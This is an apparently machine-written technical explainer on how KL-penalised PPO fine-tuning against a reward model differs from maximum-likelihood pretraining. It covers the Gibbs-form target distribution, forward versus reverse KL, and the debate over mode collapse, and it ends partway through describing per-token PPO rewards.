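# How PPO Fine-Tuning Against a Reward Model Differs from Maximum-Likelihood Pretraining in What a Language Model Learns

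## Maximum-likelihood pretraining and the stages that follow it

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text and generates text by sampling from them. Developers train these models in stages. The first and largest stage, pretraining, uses maximum-likelihood training, which adjusts the network's parameters to make a very large body of text, the corpus, as probable as possible under the model. Several shorter stages, together called post-training, then turn a model that continues documents into one that answers questions and follows instructions.

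Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is among the best known of these later stages. People mark which of two answers they prefer, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices by scoring each answer. The language model then generates answers, and an algorithm adjusts it so that high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for that step in InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose training method it later used for ChatGPT.

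Pretraining and PPO both change the same parameters in many small steps, but pretraining is meant to raise the probability of existing text, while PPO is meant to raise the reward model's score for text the language model has just produced. Other things also change between the two stages, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference between a pretrained model and a finished assistant comes from the objective.

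### The pretraining objective

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of these step-by-step probabilities:

q(x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = q(x₁) · q(x₂ | x₁) · q(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

Any distribution over sequences factorises in this way, so building text one token at a time does not limit which distributions a model can express. To generate text, one samples a token, appends it to the context and repeats.

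The pretraining loss on a sequence is the negative logarithm of its probability. The logarithm turns the product into a sum over positions:

loss(x) = −Σₜ log q(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Lambert says in *Lecture 1* of his course on RLHF and post-training that laboratories usually train on 5 trillion to more than 50 trillion tokens of text, which they select from 10 to 20 times as much raw material.

Let p be the distribution of text that the corpus samples. The expected loss is then −Σ p(x) log q(x), summed over all possible texts x. Adding and subtracting log p(x) inside the sum splits it in two:

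expected loss = −Σ p(x) log p(x) + Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)] = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

The first term, H(p), is the entropy of the corpus distribution. It measures how unpredictable the text itself is and does not depend on the model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from corpus to model, which measures how far q is from p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. The parameters that minimise the loss are therefore exactly those that minimise the divergence, a result *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) states as a proposition. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) uses coding theory to interpret the divergence as the average number of extra bits needed to encode text from p with a code built for q.

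The best attainable model therefore matches the corpus distribution, and the objective does not measure truth or quality. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn et al., 2023) compares the process that produces a corpus to a camera. The world leaves traces on the internet, developers scrape, filter and tokenize them, and the model is trained to predict the resulting tokens. If three in ten pages discussing a question give the same wrong answer, the ideal model assigns that answer a probability of 0.3 in contexts typical of pages on that question. It also reproduces disagreements between authors in the same proportions as the corpus, along with spelling errors and any spam that passed the filter.

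A base model is a model that has been pretrained but not yet fine-tuned, and its output resembles the text it was trained on. Lambert gives the example of Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B, prompted with "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The continuation names George W. Bush and then goes on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, much as a page of lists might.

The maximum-likelihood optimum also determines how varied the model's output is. Text sampled from an accurate model should be about as unpredictable to the model, per token, as real text is. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) expresses this property as an approximate equality between the model's entropy rate and its loss on real text. A model that always wrote the most typical continuation would lack this property, however good its continuations were.

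### How one token changes the model

Before it outputs probabilities, the network computes a score zᵢ for each token i in the vocabulary, which the literature calls a logit. The softmax function converts scores to probabilities: qᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ). If the corpus has token o at this position, the loss there is −log q_o, or −z_o + log Σₖ exp(zₖ). Differentiating with respect to each score gives

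∂loss/∂zᵢ = qᵢ − 1 for the observed token, and qᵢ for every other token.

Training moves against the gradient, so the push on each score is the observed outcome (1 or 0) minus the predicted probability. Suppose that after "the sky is" a model gives 60% to "blue", 25% to "grey", 10% to "clear" and 5% to "falling", and the next word in the document is "grey". The score of "grey" gets an upward push of 0.75. The other three get downward pushes of 0.60, 0.10 and 0.05, which sum to 0.75.

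Taken alone, this update treats "grey" as the only right answer. The next document may have "blue" there, and its update would raise the score of "blue" instead. Over many documents, the average push on token i's score is pᵢ − qᵢ, where pᵢ is the token's share of the corpus in that context. This average is zero when the predicted probabilities equal the frequencies, so the updates together fit a distribution even though each one aims at certainty about one token. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) proves that the loss is convex in the scores, so it has no false minima with respect to them. Its experiments also show that the gradients shrink as the probability of the target token rises.

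In pretraining, every token of the corpus provides a training signal, so a document of 1,000 tokens yields 1,000 corrections, each of which affects the score of every token in the vocabulary. In RLHF, a whole answer usually receives a single reward.

In pretraining, the context is always real text. The model predicts the 500th token from the 499 that somebody wrote, even if it would have produced different ones. Practitioners call this teacher forcing, and *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes the same mechanism in most fine-tuning on fixed answers. In use, a model has to continue its own output, including any mistakes, but the likelihood objective never scores text that the model generated.

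Errors of omission increase KL(p ‖ q) far more than errors of addition, because the divergence is an average over what the corpus contains. If a continuation makes up 10% of the corpus in some context, a model that gives it a probability of one in a million, but is otherwise correct in its proportions, has a divergence of about 1.06 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). A second model that keeps everything in the corpus in the right proportions, but puts a tenth of its probability on continuations that never occur there, has a divergence of −ln 0.9, or about 0.11 nats. *AdaSD* (2025) points out that an event that is frequent in the data but rare under the model can make the divergence arbitrarily large. Maximum likelihood therefore favours models that cover everything in the corpus, even if they also produce some nonsense.

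### Why shading the probabilities gains nothing

A scoring rule grades probability forecasts once the outcome is known. The rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected grade by reporting the true probabilities, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. Log loss is strictly proper because, by the decomposition above, any report q other than p adds KL(p ‖ q) to the expected loss.

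Suppose that in some context the corpus continues with "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30%. The table gives the expected log loss for four possible predictions. For contrast, it also gives the expected value of a linear score, which is the probability the model assigned to the token that occurred.

| Probability the model gives "yes" | Expected log loss (lower is better) | Expected linear score (higher is better) |
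|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 70% | 0.611 | 0.580 |
| 90% | 0.765 | 0.660 |
| 99% | 1.389 | 0.696 |

Log loss is lowest when the model gives "yes" a probability of 70%. Predicting 50% raises the loss a little, and predicting 99% more than doubles it, because the penalty is large in the 30% of cases where "no" comes next. The linear score keeps rising as the prediction approaches certainty, so a model trained on it would learn to put all its probability on "yes".

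The guarantee applies to the optimum, which a finite network trained on finite data only approaches, so whether real base models are calibrated has to be measured. It also applies to frequencies in the corpus, which may differ from frequencies in the world. Finally, it covers the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, not its written statements of confidence, such as "I am 90% sure."

### From base model to assistant

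InstructGPT made a three-step recipe standard. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect demonstrations, usually prompts with good answers, and continue training the model on them. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) states that SFT uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining, the one given above. In SFT it is summed over the tokens of the answer. The loss is again lowest when the model matches the distribution of its training text, but that text now consists of answers in the style the developers chose. The scale is also much smaller than in pretraining. By Lambert's rough count, InstructGPT used about 10,000 demonstrations for SFT, 100,000 comparisons for the second step and 100,000 prompts for the third.

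In the second step, annotators compare two answers to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model r(x, y) so that the difference between two answers' scores predicts which one people prefer.

The third step is reinforcement learning. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, his textbook on the subject, describes the loop. The language model, which in this setting goes by the name of policy and the symbol π, receives a prompt x from a dataset and generates an answer y. The reward model scores it. A frozen copy of the model from before this step, the reference model π_ref, computes the probability it would have given to the same answer, and the training code charges the policy for the difference. PPO then updates the parameters, with the help of a fourth network, the critic, that estimates how much reward to expect from each point in an answer. The objective is

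J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the average runs over prompts from the dataset and answers from the policy, and the coefficient β sets the price of departing from the reference model. The training is on-policy: its data are samples from the current model. Apart from the prompts, no human-written text enters this step. Human judgement reaches the policy only through the reward model's numbers, and the corpus only through π_ref.

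PPO against a learned reward model was the standard recipe in 2022 and is now one option among several. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, trace the change through published recipes. Llama 3 (2024) used its reward model only to filter samples, then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the preferred and rejected answers themselves. DeepSeek R1 (2025) centred on large-scale reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, meaning automatic checks such as whether the final answer is correct. Its algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't need the critic that PPO uses. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that its developers chose verifiable rewards because noise from a learned reward model could dominate the gradient. Wei,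 Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, recount that open developers largely abandoned critics after R1 but that interest has since revived. Across more than 1,200 training runs, they found that PPO generally did better with small batches, while GRPO often matched or beat it with larger ones. Their rewards came from automatic checks and simulated control tasks, so the results compare the optimisers but don't cover learned reward models. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) still calls PPO and its variants the most widely used reinforcement-learning algorithms for language models, but it counts GRPO among those variants. As a rule of thumb, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends PPO only for graded scores from a reward model and GRPO for right-or-wrong checks.

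### Forward and reverse KL

Both objectives contain a KL divergence, but the order of the arguments differs. Pretraining minimises the forward KL, KL(p ‖ q), which averages over the distribution to be matched. The penalty in RLHF is the reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π_ref), which averages log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over the model's own samples.

A distribution with two peaks shows the difference. Suppose 48% of a film's reviews give it one star, 1% give it two, 2% give it three, 1% give it four and 48% give it five, and only two models of these ratings are available. The first model assigns 20% probability to each rating. The second assigns 96% to one star and 1% to each of the others.

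| Model | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Even spread | 0.73 | 1.31 |
| Nearly all on one star | 1.54 | 0.62 |

Forward KL is lower for the even spread. The one-sided model gives only 1% to five-star reviews, which make up 48% of the real reviews that forward KL averages over. Reverse KL is lower for the one-sided model because it averages over the model's own samples. Almost all of these are a rating that real reviewers often gave, and the missing five-star reviews barely affect the average because the model almost never generates one. The even spread does badly on reverse KL because 60% of its samples are ratings that hardly anyone gave. Machine learning writers therefore call forward KL mass-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking, a mode being a peak of the distribution.

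These labels can mislead when applied to RLHF, because the KL penalty does not by itself make the policy narrow. The two directions disagree here only because neither model can match the reviews. A model free to take any shape would reach zero on both measures at the same point, the true distribution. In RLHF, the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, where the penalty is already zero, so any narrowing has to come from the reward or from the way training optimizes it. The direction of the KL determines how large the penalty for that narrowing is. If the reference model splits its probability evenly between two answers and the policy drops one of them altogether, the reverse KL is ln 2, about 0.69 nats, while the forward KL would be infinite.

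### Supervised fine-tuning as the control

Comparing a base model with the finished assistant mixes the effect of PPO's objective with the effects of several other changes. The assistant was also trained on different text, in a format of prompts and answers, on topics that its developers selected. Evaluators usually query it through a chat template that the base model was not trained on.

In Lambert's example about the president, the base model rambles, while Tülu 3 405B, an openly documented model with full post-training, responds to the same opening words in two tidy sentences, saying that Bush was president and served from January 2001 to January 2009. Lambert attributes the question-and-answer format to SFT, though the contrast could easily be mistaken for an effect of human feedback. Tülu 3's post-training, as Lambert and Timbers list it, consists of SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement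 learning with verifiable rewards. No stage uses reinforcement learning against a learned reward model.

SFT keeps the likelihood objective but changes the data, so any differences between the base model and the SFT model come from new text, new format and further training, not from reward maximisation. The effects of the reinforcement-learning stage can be isolated by comparing the SFT model with the same model after PPO. A finding that an assistant is less varied or worse calibrated than its base model is therefore weak evidence about PPO until someone has also measured the SFT model.

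The measured benefit of reinforcement learning can depend heavily on the model it starts from. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) began with a pilot that compared SFT and GRPO, each starting from the base model. SFT alone nearly solved the benchmark, so training on demonstrations might have produced the same gains as GRPO. The experimenters therefore changed the question and pre-registered a second stage, which measures what GRPO adds to a model that has already gone through SFT.

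The control is imperfect because moving from SFT to PPO changes more than the objective. The training text switches from fixed demonstrations to the model's own samples, and the reward model adds information about preferences that the demonstrations may lack. Rejection sampling, which Lambert describes as the simplest form of preference optimisation, can provide a closer comparison with PPO. The current model generates several answers to each prompt, and developers fine-tune on the answers the reward model scores highest, using the ordinary SFT loss. As in PPO, the samples come from the model and the feedback comes from the reward model, but the update is still a likelihood update on chosen text. If an effect appears under both methods, the clipped PPO update cannot be its sole cause, and selection by the reward model becomes a more likely explanation.

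## The distribution that reward maximisation aims at

The best solution to the pretraining loss is the distribution of the corpus. The penalised objective of RLHF also has a known best solution, which a short formula describes. This solution is the target distribution, whether or not training reaches it. Knowing the target helps to separate the effects of the objective from those of PPO or the limits of the network.

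The rest of this section considers a single prompt, where π(y) is the policy's probability of producing the whole answer y, and r(y) is that answer's reward. The derivation applies to any source of reward, including learned reward models and automatic checks.

### Expected reward without a penalty

Suppose that training maximised expected reward and nothing else:

E[r(y)] = Σ π(y) r(y)

This sum is linear in the probabilities. Moving probability ε from one answer to another changes the sum by ε times the difference in their rewards, however much probability either answer already has. So if a single answer scores highest, the optimal policy gives it probability 1. The linear score in the earlier yes-or-no example rewarded certainty for the same reason. If several answers tie for the top score, every way of dividing the probability among them is equally good, including giving it all to one.

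Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this outcome distribution collapse and distinguish it from two more familiar problems in reinforcement learning, poor exploration and a flawed reward. Better exploration would not prevent it, because a learner that sampled all possible texts evenly would still have the same optimum. Even if r captured human preferences perfectly, the optimum would be to always produce the single best text. Korbak et al. cite reports of lost fluency and variety in models trained on reward for translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation.

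*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the pressure toward mode collapse to the expected-reward objective, and treats the KL penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so a common outcome receives less reward each time it occurs. The resulting policy gives each outcome a probability proportional to its reward. Two outcomes with rewards of 1 and 3 would get probabilities of 25% and 75%, whereas plain reward maximisation would give all the probability to the second.

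### The optimum with a KL penalty

With the penalty written out, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

and the probabilities must sum to 1. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, gives the standard derivation, which handles that constraint with a Lagrange multiplier, a constant λ to be solved for along with the probabilities. Differentiating with respect to the probability of one answer and setting the result to zero gives

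r(y) − β (log [π(y) / π_ref(y)] + 1) − λ = 0

Solving for the logarithm:

log [π(y) / π_ref(y)] = r(y)/β − (λ + β)/β

Exponentiating both sides:

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) · exp(−(λ + β)/β)

The last factor is the same for every answer, so the requirement that probabilities sum to 1 fixes its value. The optimum is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The objective is strictly concave in the probabilities, so only this distribution maximises it. Physicists and statisticians call this form a Gibbs or Boltzmann distribution.

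The formula multiplies each answer's reference probability by an exponential function of its reward, then rescales the results. Rearranging it shows that r(y) − β log [π*(y) / π_ref(y)] equals β log Z for every answer. Up to a constant shared by all answers, this expression is the marginal gain from giving an answer more probability. The penalty makes that gain shrink as the answer's probability rises, whereas under plain expected reward it would stay fixed. Since the gain is the same for every answer at π*, shifting probability between answers cannot improve the objective.

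Only the ratio of reward to β enters the formula, so a value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the distribution unchanged, because dividing by Z cancels it.

An answer with zero reference probability stays at zero, and every other answer keeps some probability as long as rewards are finite. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because a softmax never outputs exactly zero and so the optimal policy can never become deterministic. This guarantee is weak because an answer can have a nonzero probability and still be too rare for anyone to see.

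### A worked example with four answers

Suppose a prompt has only four possible answers, A to D. The reference model usually gives A, which has the lowest reward, and rarely gives D, which has the highest.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Target at β = 1 | Target at β = 0.2 | Optimum without a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.0005 | 0 |
| B | 0.25 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0 |
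| C | 0.10 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0 |
| D | 0.05 | 2 | 0.19 | 0.95 | 1 |

At β = 1, the formula multiplies A's probability by 1, B's and C's by e (about 2.72) and D's by e² (about 7.39). The products are 0.60, 0.68, 0.27 and 0.37, which sum to 1.92. Dividing each product by that sum gives the fourth column. At β = 0.2, the multipliers are 1, 148 and 22,026, so D ends up with nearly all the probability, although it started with only a twentieth.

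As the penalty weakens, entropy first rises and then falls. It is 1.03 nats for the reference model, 1.32 at β = 1, about 1.34 at its peak near β = 0.8, and 0.21 at β = 0.2. It rises at first because the reference model concentrates on a poor answer, and giving the reward moderate weight spreads that probability over better ones. Once D is the most probable answer, lowering β further increases its lead, which eventually reduces entropy. The reward objective can therefore make a model's output more or less varied, depending on where the reference model's probability was concentrated and how strongly training weights the reward.

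Unlike the other pairs, B and C have equal rewards, so the formula multiplies both by the same number, and B remains 2.5 times as probable as C at every value of β.

### Two different KL divergences

Taking the logarithm of the formula for π* and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log [π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β log Z

Substituting this for the reward in J makes the reference probabilities cancel:

J(π) = Σ π(y) · (β log Z + β log π*(y) − β log π(y)) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

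*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states the same identity. Since β log Z does not depend on the policy, maximising the penalised reward is equivalent to minimising the reverse KL from the policy to the target.

This KL is easy to confuse with the penalty. KL(π ‖ π_ref) measures the distance from where the policy started, and the objective charges for it. KL(π ‖ π*) measures the distance from the target, and it is what remains after reward and penalty have been added together. Three policies for the four-answer example, all at β = 1, show how far apart the two can be:

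| Policy | Expected reward | KL(π ‖ π_ref), the penalty | Objective J | KL(π ‖ π*), distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Target π* | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Always D | 2.00 | 3.00 | −1.00 | 1.65 |

In every row, the last two columns sum to 0.65, which is β log Z. The penalty for moving away from the reference model is 0.23, and the target's average reward exceeds the reference model's by more than that.

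Pretraining also matches the model to a distribution, the one the corpus was drawn from. Developers have samples from that distribution but no formula for its probabilities, so forward KL is suitable because it averages over the corpus. They have no samples from π*, but for any answer y the policy generates, they can compute its probability under π* up to the constant Z, as π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β). This is enough to minimise reverse KL, because reverse KL averages over the policy's own answers and the unknown Z drops out of the gradient.

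A likelihood loss can also target π*. Fan proves that sampling answers from the reference model, weighting each by exp(r(y)/β) and applying the ordinary SFT loss minimises the forward KL from π* to the model. In matched-budget experiments on Alibaba's open Qwen3 models, this weighted training performed about as well as standard baselines. Fine-tuning on the highest-scoring samples, the rejection sampling described earlier, is a rougher version of the same idea. Reward can therefore reshape the target without any reinforcement-learning update, but the weighting becomes fragile when β is small. In the example at β = 0.2, almost all the weight falls on D, which turns up once in twenty samples, and a real prompt may have excellent answers too rare to appear in any practical number of samples.

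### The Bayesian reading and its critics

The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule, in which the posterior is proportional to the prior multiplied by the likelihood of the evidence. Korbak and colleagues treat the reference model as the prior, exp(r(y)/β) as the evidence that the reward provides about each answer, and π* as the posterior. In this view, penalised reinforcement learning is variational inference, a standard technique that approximates a posterior by searching for the closest distribution in a family that is easier to work with.

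Their appendix gives a concrete example of what the evidence can be. If rewards are never positive, exp(r(y)) lies between 0 and 1 and can serve as the probability that a text y passes some test. For example, if r(y) is the log-probability that y is inoffensive, then π* at β = 1 is the reference model's distribution over texts, conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

The four-answer example fits this scheme if we subtract 2 from every reward, which leaves the target unchanged. A filter that passed A 13.5% of the time, B and C 36.8% of the time and D always would let through 26% of the reference model's samples, and those samples would follow the β = 1 target exactly. Changing β to 0.2 raises each pass rate to the fifth power, as if an answer had to pass the same test five times independently, and at β = 0.001 it would have to pass a thousand times. Fan calls this a generalised Bayes update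 because developers choose the strength of the evidence.

Korbak and colleagues conclude that developers should separate the choice of target from the method of approximating it. For example, filtering samples from an unchanged reference model can approximate the same posterior as fine-tuning. If a model disappoints, the target may have been bad, or training may have failed to reach a good one, and these problems need different fixes.

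Korbak and colleagues conclude, more contentiously, that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. The objective can be written as reward maximisation by folding the KL penalty into the reward, as r(y) + β (log π_ref(y) − log π(y)), but this reward depends on the policy being trained. They also point out that maximising reward without matching a distribution makes models degenerate, while generative distributional control, which matches a target through forward KL and is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets results comparable to KL-penalised reinforcement learning. They infer that RLHF succeeds because it matches a distribution. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), generalises the point by treating RLHF as a special case of distribution matching.

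Other alignment researchers disputed that collapse is a fault. If one answer is best, they argued, a good decision-maker should choose it every time, just as a route planner should return the shortest route and not a random selection of short ones. Collapse onto a bad answer would be harmful, but the reward would be to blame. Anyone who wants ten different attempts at a problem can build that into the reward, for example by crediting an attempt for succeeding where the previous ones failed. On this view, closeness to web text has no value in itself, and the penalty is a practical way to keep the policy exploring and stop it from changing faster than the reward model can follow.

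One reply to these critics was that people may never be able to give reliable feedback on some matters, such as whether a hard claim is true, and that a prior learned from human writing then protects against errors in the reward. Another was that some developers want a model that predicts text under a given condition. Korbak and colleagues add that a full distribution is useful even when the user needs only one answer. Developers can use it to measure the model's uncertainty, and sampling several solutions and taking the most common result often works better than using the single most probable output.

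Both sides accept the formula for π* but disagree about whether the reference distribution is worth preserving or is only a convenient starting point. The critics are right that the case against collapse depends on a reason to want variety, and the derivation doesn't provide one. The Bayesian reading also gives less protection against collapse than its language suggests. Korbak and colleagues say that it explains how penalised training keeps the original model's fluency and diversity, but at β = 0.2 the posterior in the example is almost as concentrated as the unpenalised optimum. They acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

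### How rewards and reference probabilities shape the target

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, ask how varied the target is under the settings that developers commonly use. Their main tool is the ratio between the target probabilities of two answers, from which Z cancels:

log [π*(y₁) / π*(y₂)] = log [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)] / β

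The log-odds between two answers are thus the reference model's log-odds plus the reward gap divided by β.

When two answers are equally likely under the reference model, the ratio of their target probabilities depends only on the reward gap and grows exponentially with it. With β = 0.001, a value GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, a gap of 0.1 makes the better answer e¹⁰⁰ times as probable, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³. The worse answer's probability is not zero, but it is too small for the answer to appear in practice. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) applies the same formula to whole solution strategies and bounds the reward lead a strategy needs to dominate. By that bound, a strategy with a reference probability of one in a million takes at least 99% of the target distribution once its reward exceeds every other strategy's by about 18.4β, which is 0.0184 at β = 0.001.

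A learned reward model rarely gives two answers exactly the same score, even when people would judge them equally good. The target distribution magnifies these small differences. How much this matters depends on the scale of the rewards. A gap of 0.1 is large when rewards run from 0 to 1, but small when scores differ by several points from one answer to the next.

Automatic checks usually give every correct answer a reward of 1. The second term of the formula is then zero for any two correct answers, so their ratio in the target is the same as in the reference model. If the reference model gives one correct method 15 times as often as another, so does the target. Lowering β makes wrong answers less likely but doesn't change this ratio. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as collapse, because they call a target multimodal only if all high-reward answers have high probability. "Collapse" is a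 strong word for this case, because the objective leaves the reference model's relative preferences among correct answers unchanged.

When two answers differ in both reward and reference probability, they become equally probable at one value of β, which is the reward gap divided by the gap in reference log-probability. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 100 possible outputs and two well-rewarded regions. The region more familiar to the reference model had a reward of 0.75, and the rarer one had a reward of 1. The predicted crossover was at β ≈ 0.132, and the rarer region did become the more probable one under the trained policy between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. In the four-answer example, A is the most probable answer above β ≈ 1.14, B between β ≈ 1.14 and β ≈ 0.62, and D below β ≈ 0.62.

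Their remedy, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards so that the target gives all good answers equal probability. MARA sets a reward threshold for a good answer and picks as its anchor the good answer that is most likely under the reference model. Every other good answer gets the anchor's reward plus a bonus, which is β times the log of the ratio of the anchor's probability to that answer's probability under the reference model. The bonus exactly offsets the answer's lower probability under the reference model. With a threshold of 1 in the four-answer example, B is the anchor, and at β = 0.2 the target becomes about 33% each for B, C and D and 0.5% for A. D loses its advantage over B and C because MARA treats all answers above the threshold as equally good.

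GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chat prompts with a learned reward model, which is closer to RLHF. Ordinary training barely changed the number of meaningfully different answers out of ten per prompt, which was 4.01 for the starting model, 3.96 after GRPO and 3.88 after RLOO, another algorithm without a critic. Variety in word sequences rose, while variety in meaning, measured by comparing vector representations of the answers, fell from 0.220 to about 0.19. Collapse was therefore mild in this setting. MARA reached 4.14 distinct answers with the usual reverse penalty and 4.62 with a forward one, but the standard errors are about 0.25, so only the second figure suggests a real gain. In a third test, on models that propose drug molecules, MARA generally found somewhat more high-scoring molecules than the standard algorithm but did not consistently increase broader structural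 diversity.

### The dispute over mode-seeking

A policy able to represent π* would recover all of its modes, even though the KL penalty is a reverse KL. Many researchers blame lost variety on this penalty because reverse KL is mode-seeking, which they take to mean that the policy settles on one mode. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this intuition comes from models too simple to fit the target distribution, as with the two models of film reviews earlier. When they fitted a two-peaked target with a single bell curve, the reverse-KL fit covered one peak, while the forward-KL fit spread across both. They then fitted a two-peaked target with a model free to set each probability separately, and both directions recovered both peaks.

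Reversing the penalty to KL(π_ref ‖ π) does not guarantee variety either. The optimum becomes βπ_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Of the four answers, the best one, D, gets 41% at β = 1, compared with 19% under the usual penalty, and 87% at β = 0.2, compared with 95%. The usual intuition that forward KL is mass-covering doesn't carry over, because the gradient of this objective isn't the gradient of a forward KL to any fixed target.

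The older explanation persists in recent work. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that policy-gradient training, which includes PPO and GRPO, implicitly minimises reverse KL and inherits its mode-seeking behaviour, and that the penalty does not prevent this. Its argument takes the limit in which the target itself shrinks to the highest-reward answer. A flexible model that minimised forward KL would collapse onto the same answer in that limit, so the argument shows the effect of a narrow target more than the effect of the KL direction. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also describe reverse KL as mode-seeking and propose other divergences. Models trained on verifiable rewards can get better on the first attempt but worse when allowed many, and the proposed divergences are meant to prevent that decline.

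*ARMOR* (2026) cites GX-Chen and colleagues but still attributes collapse to the mode-seeking nature of reverse KL. Its more specific claim, that the KL penalty is small when the policy stops giving some valid answers, is easier to defend. At β = 0.001, dropping one of two equally likely answers adds a penalty of β ln 2, or about 0.0007 units of reward, so the penalty does almost nothing to counter anything that narrows the policy.

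According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the mode-seeking account can be right when the network cannot represent the target distribution. Matching the target means producing every valid answer in the reference model's proportions and never an invalid one, which is much harder than repeating a single valid answer. For example, suppose the reference model is right half the time. One policy gives all the correct answers in their original proportions but is wrong 1% of the time, and its objective is about 0.99 − 0.64β. Another always gives the same correct answer, which had a reference probability of 5%, and its objective is about 1 − 3.00β. The varied policy scores higher at β = 0.01, but the repetitive one scores higher once β falls below about 0.004. The paper presents its general conclusion, that a small β drives collapse when the model cannot reach the target, as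 a qualitative prediction.

The disagreement therefore depends on how closely a large network can approach its target, which the formula for π* does not determine. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* is more cautious in the abstract of its ICLR 2026 version than in the 2025 text. The abstract says that the penalty determines both the shape of the target and the divergence that training implicitly minimises, and that the penalty's role is more nuanced than generic mode-seeking or mass-covering.

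### A task where training missed the target

The clearest evidence that the target is only part of the explanation comes from a simple task. GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to pick 1 or 2 uniformly at random and give the number in a fixed format. Either number in that format received a reward of 1, and anything else received 0. They trained the model with several penalty coefficients, from 0.001 to 0.03 in the main comparison, and repeated the runs with different random seeds.

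Most runs reached nearly the full reward. All but one of the runs with the ordinary objective ended with the model producing only one number, usually 1, which was already more likely under the starting model. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers almost equally often.

The two numbers earn the same reward, so the exact optimum keeps them in the reference model's ratio. If the reference model gives 1 twice as often as 2, the optimum does too. A policy that always gives 1 exaggerates this preference and one that always gives 2 reverses it, so neither matches the optimum.

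This can happen partly because the objective is only slightly higher for the optimal policy than for a fully collapsed one. For a reference model that splits its valid answers evenly, the difference is β · ln 2. Across the coefficients in the main comparison, that is between 0.0007 and 0.02, where a correct answer earns 1. With such a small difference, randomness in sampling and updating can largely decide which of the two policies training reaches.

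## How a PPO update changes the model

The formula for the target distribution describes the result of perfect training. It doesn't account for how many updates a run makes, which answers the model happens to sample, and how the training code estimates the penalty. These details matter, because most runs of the task with two equally good numbers ended far from the optimum.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman et al., 2017) introduced PPO and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) used PPO to train GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, against a reward model fitted to human choices.

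### From a batch of answers to per-token rewards

Each iteration starts with a batch of prompts, and the policy writes an answer to each. In the style tasks of Ziegler and colleagues, a batch held 1,024 excerpts from books, and the policy continued each one with 24 tokens. The training code assigns the reward model's score for each answer to its last token.

The KL penalty applies at every token. Writing π_old for the policy that generated the batch, the reward at position t is

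R_t = −β log [π_old(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t)]

with the reward model's score r(x, y) added at the final token. The logarithms of the token ratios sum to the logarithm of the ratio for the whole answer, so the charges for an answer average β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), as the objective J requires. A single charge can be negative: a token that the policy finds less likely than the reference model does earns a small bonus.

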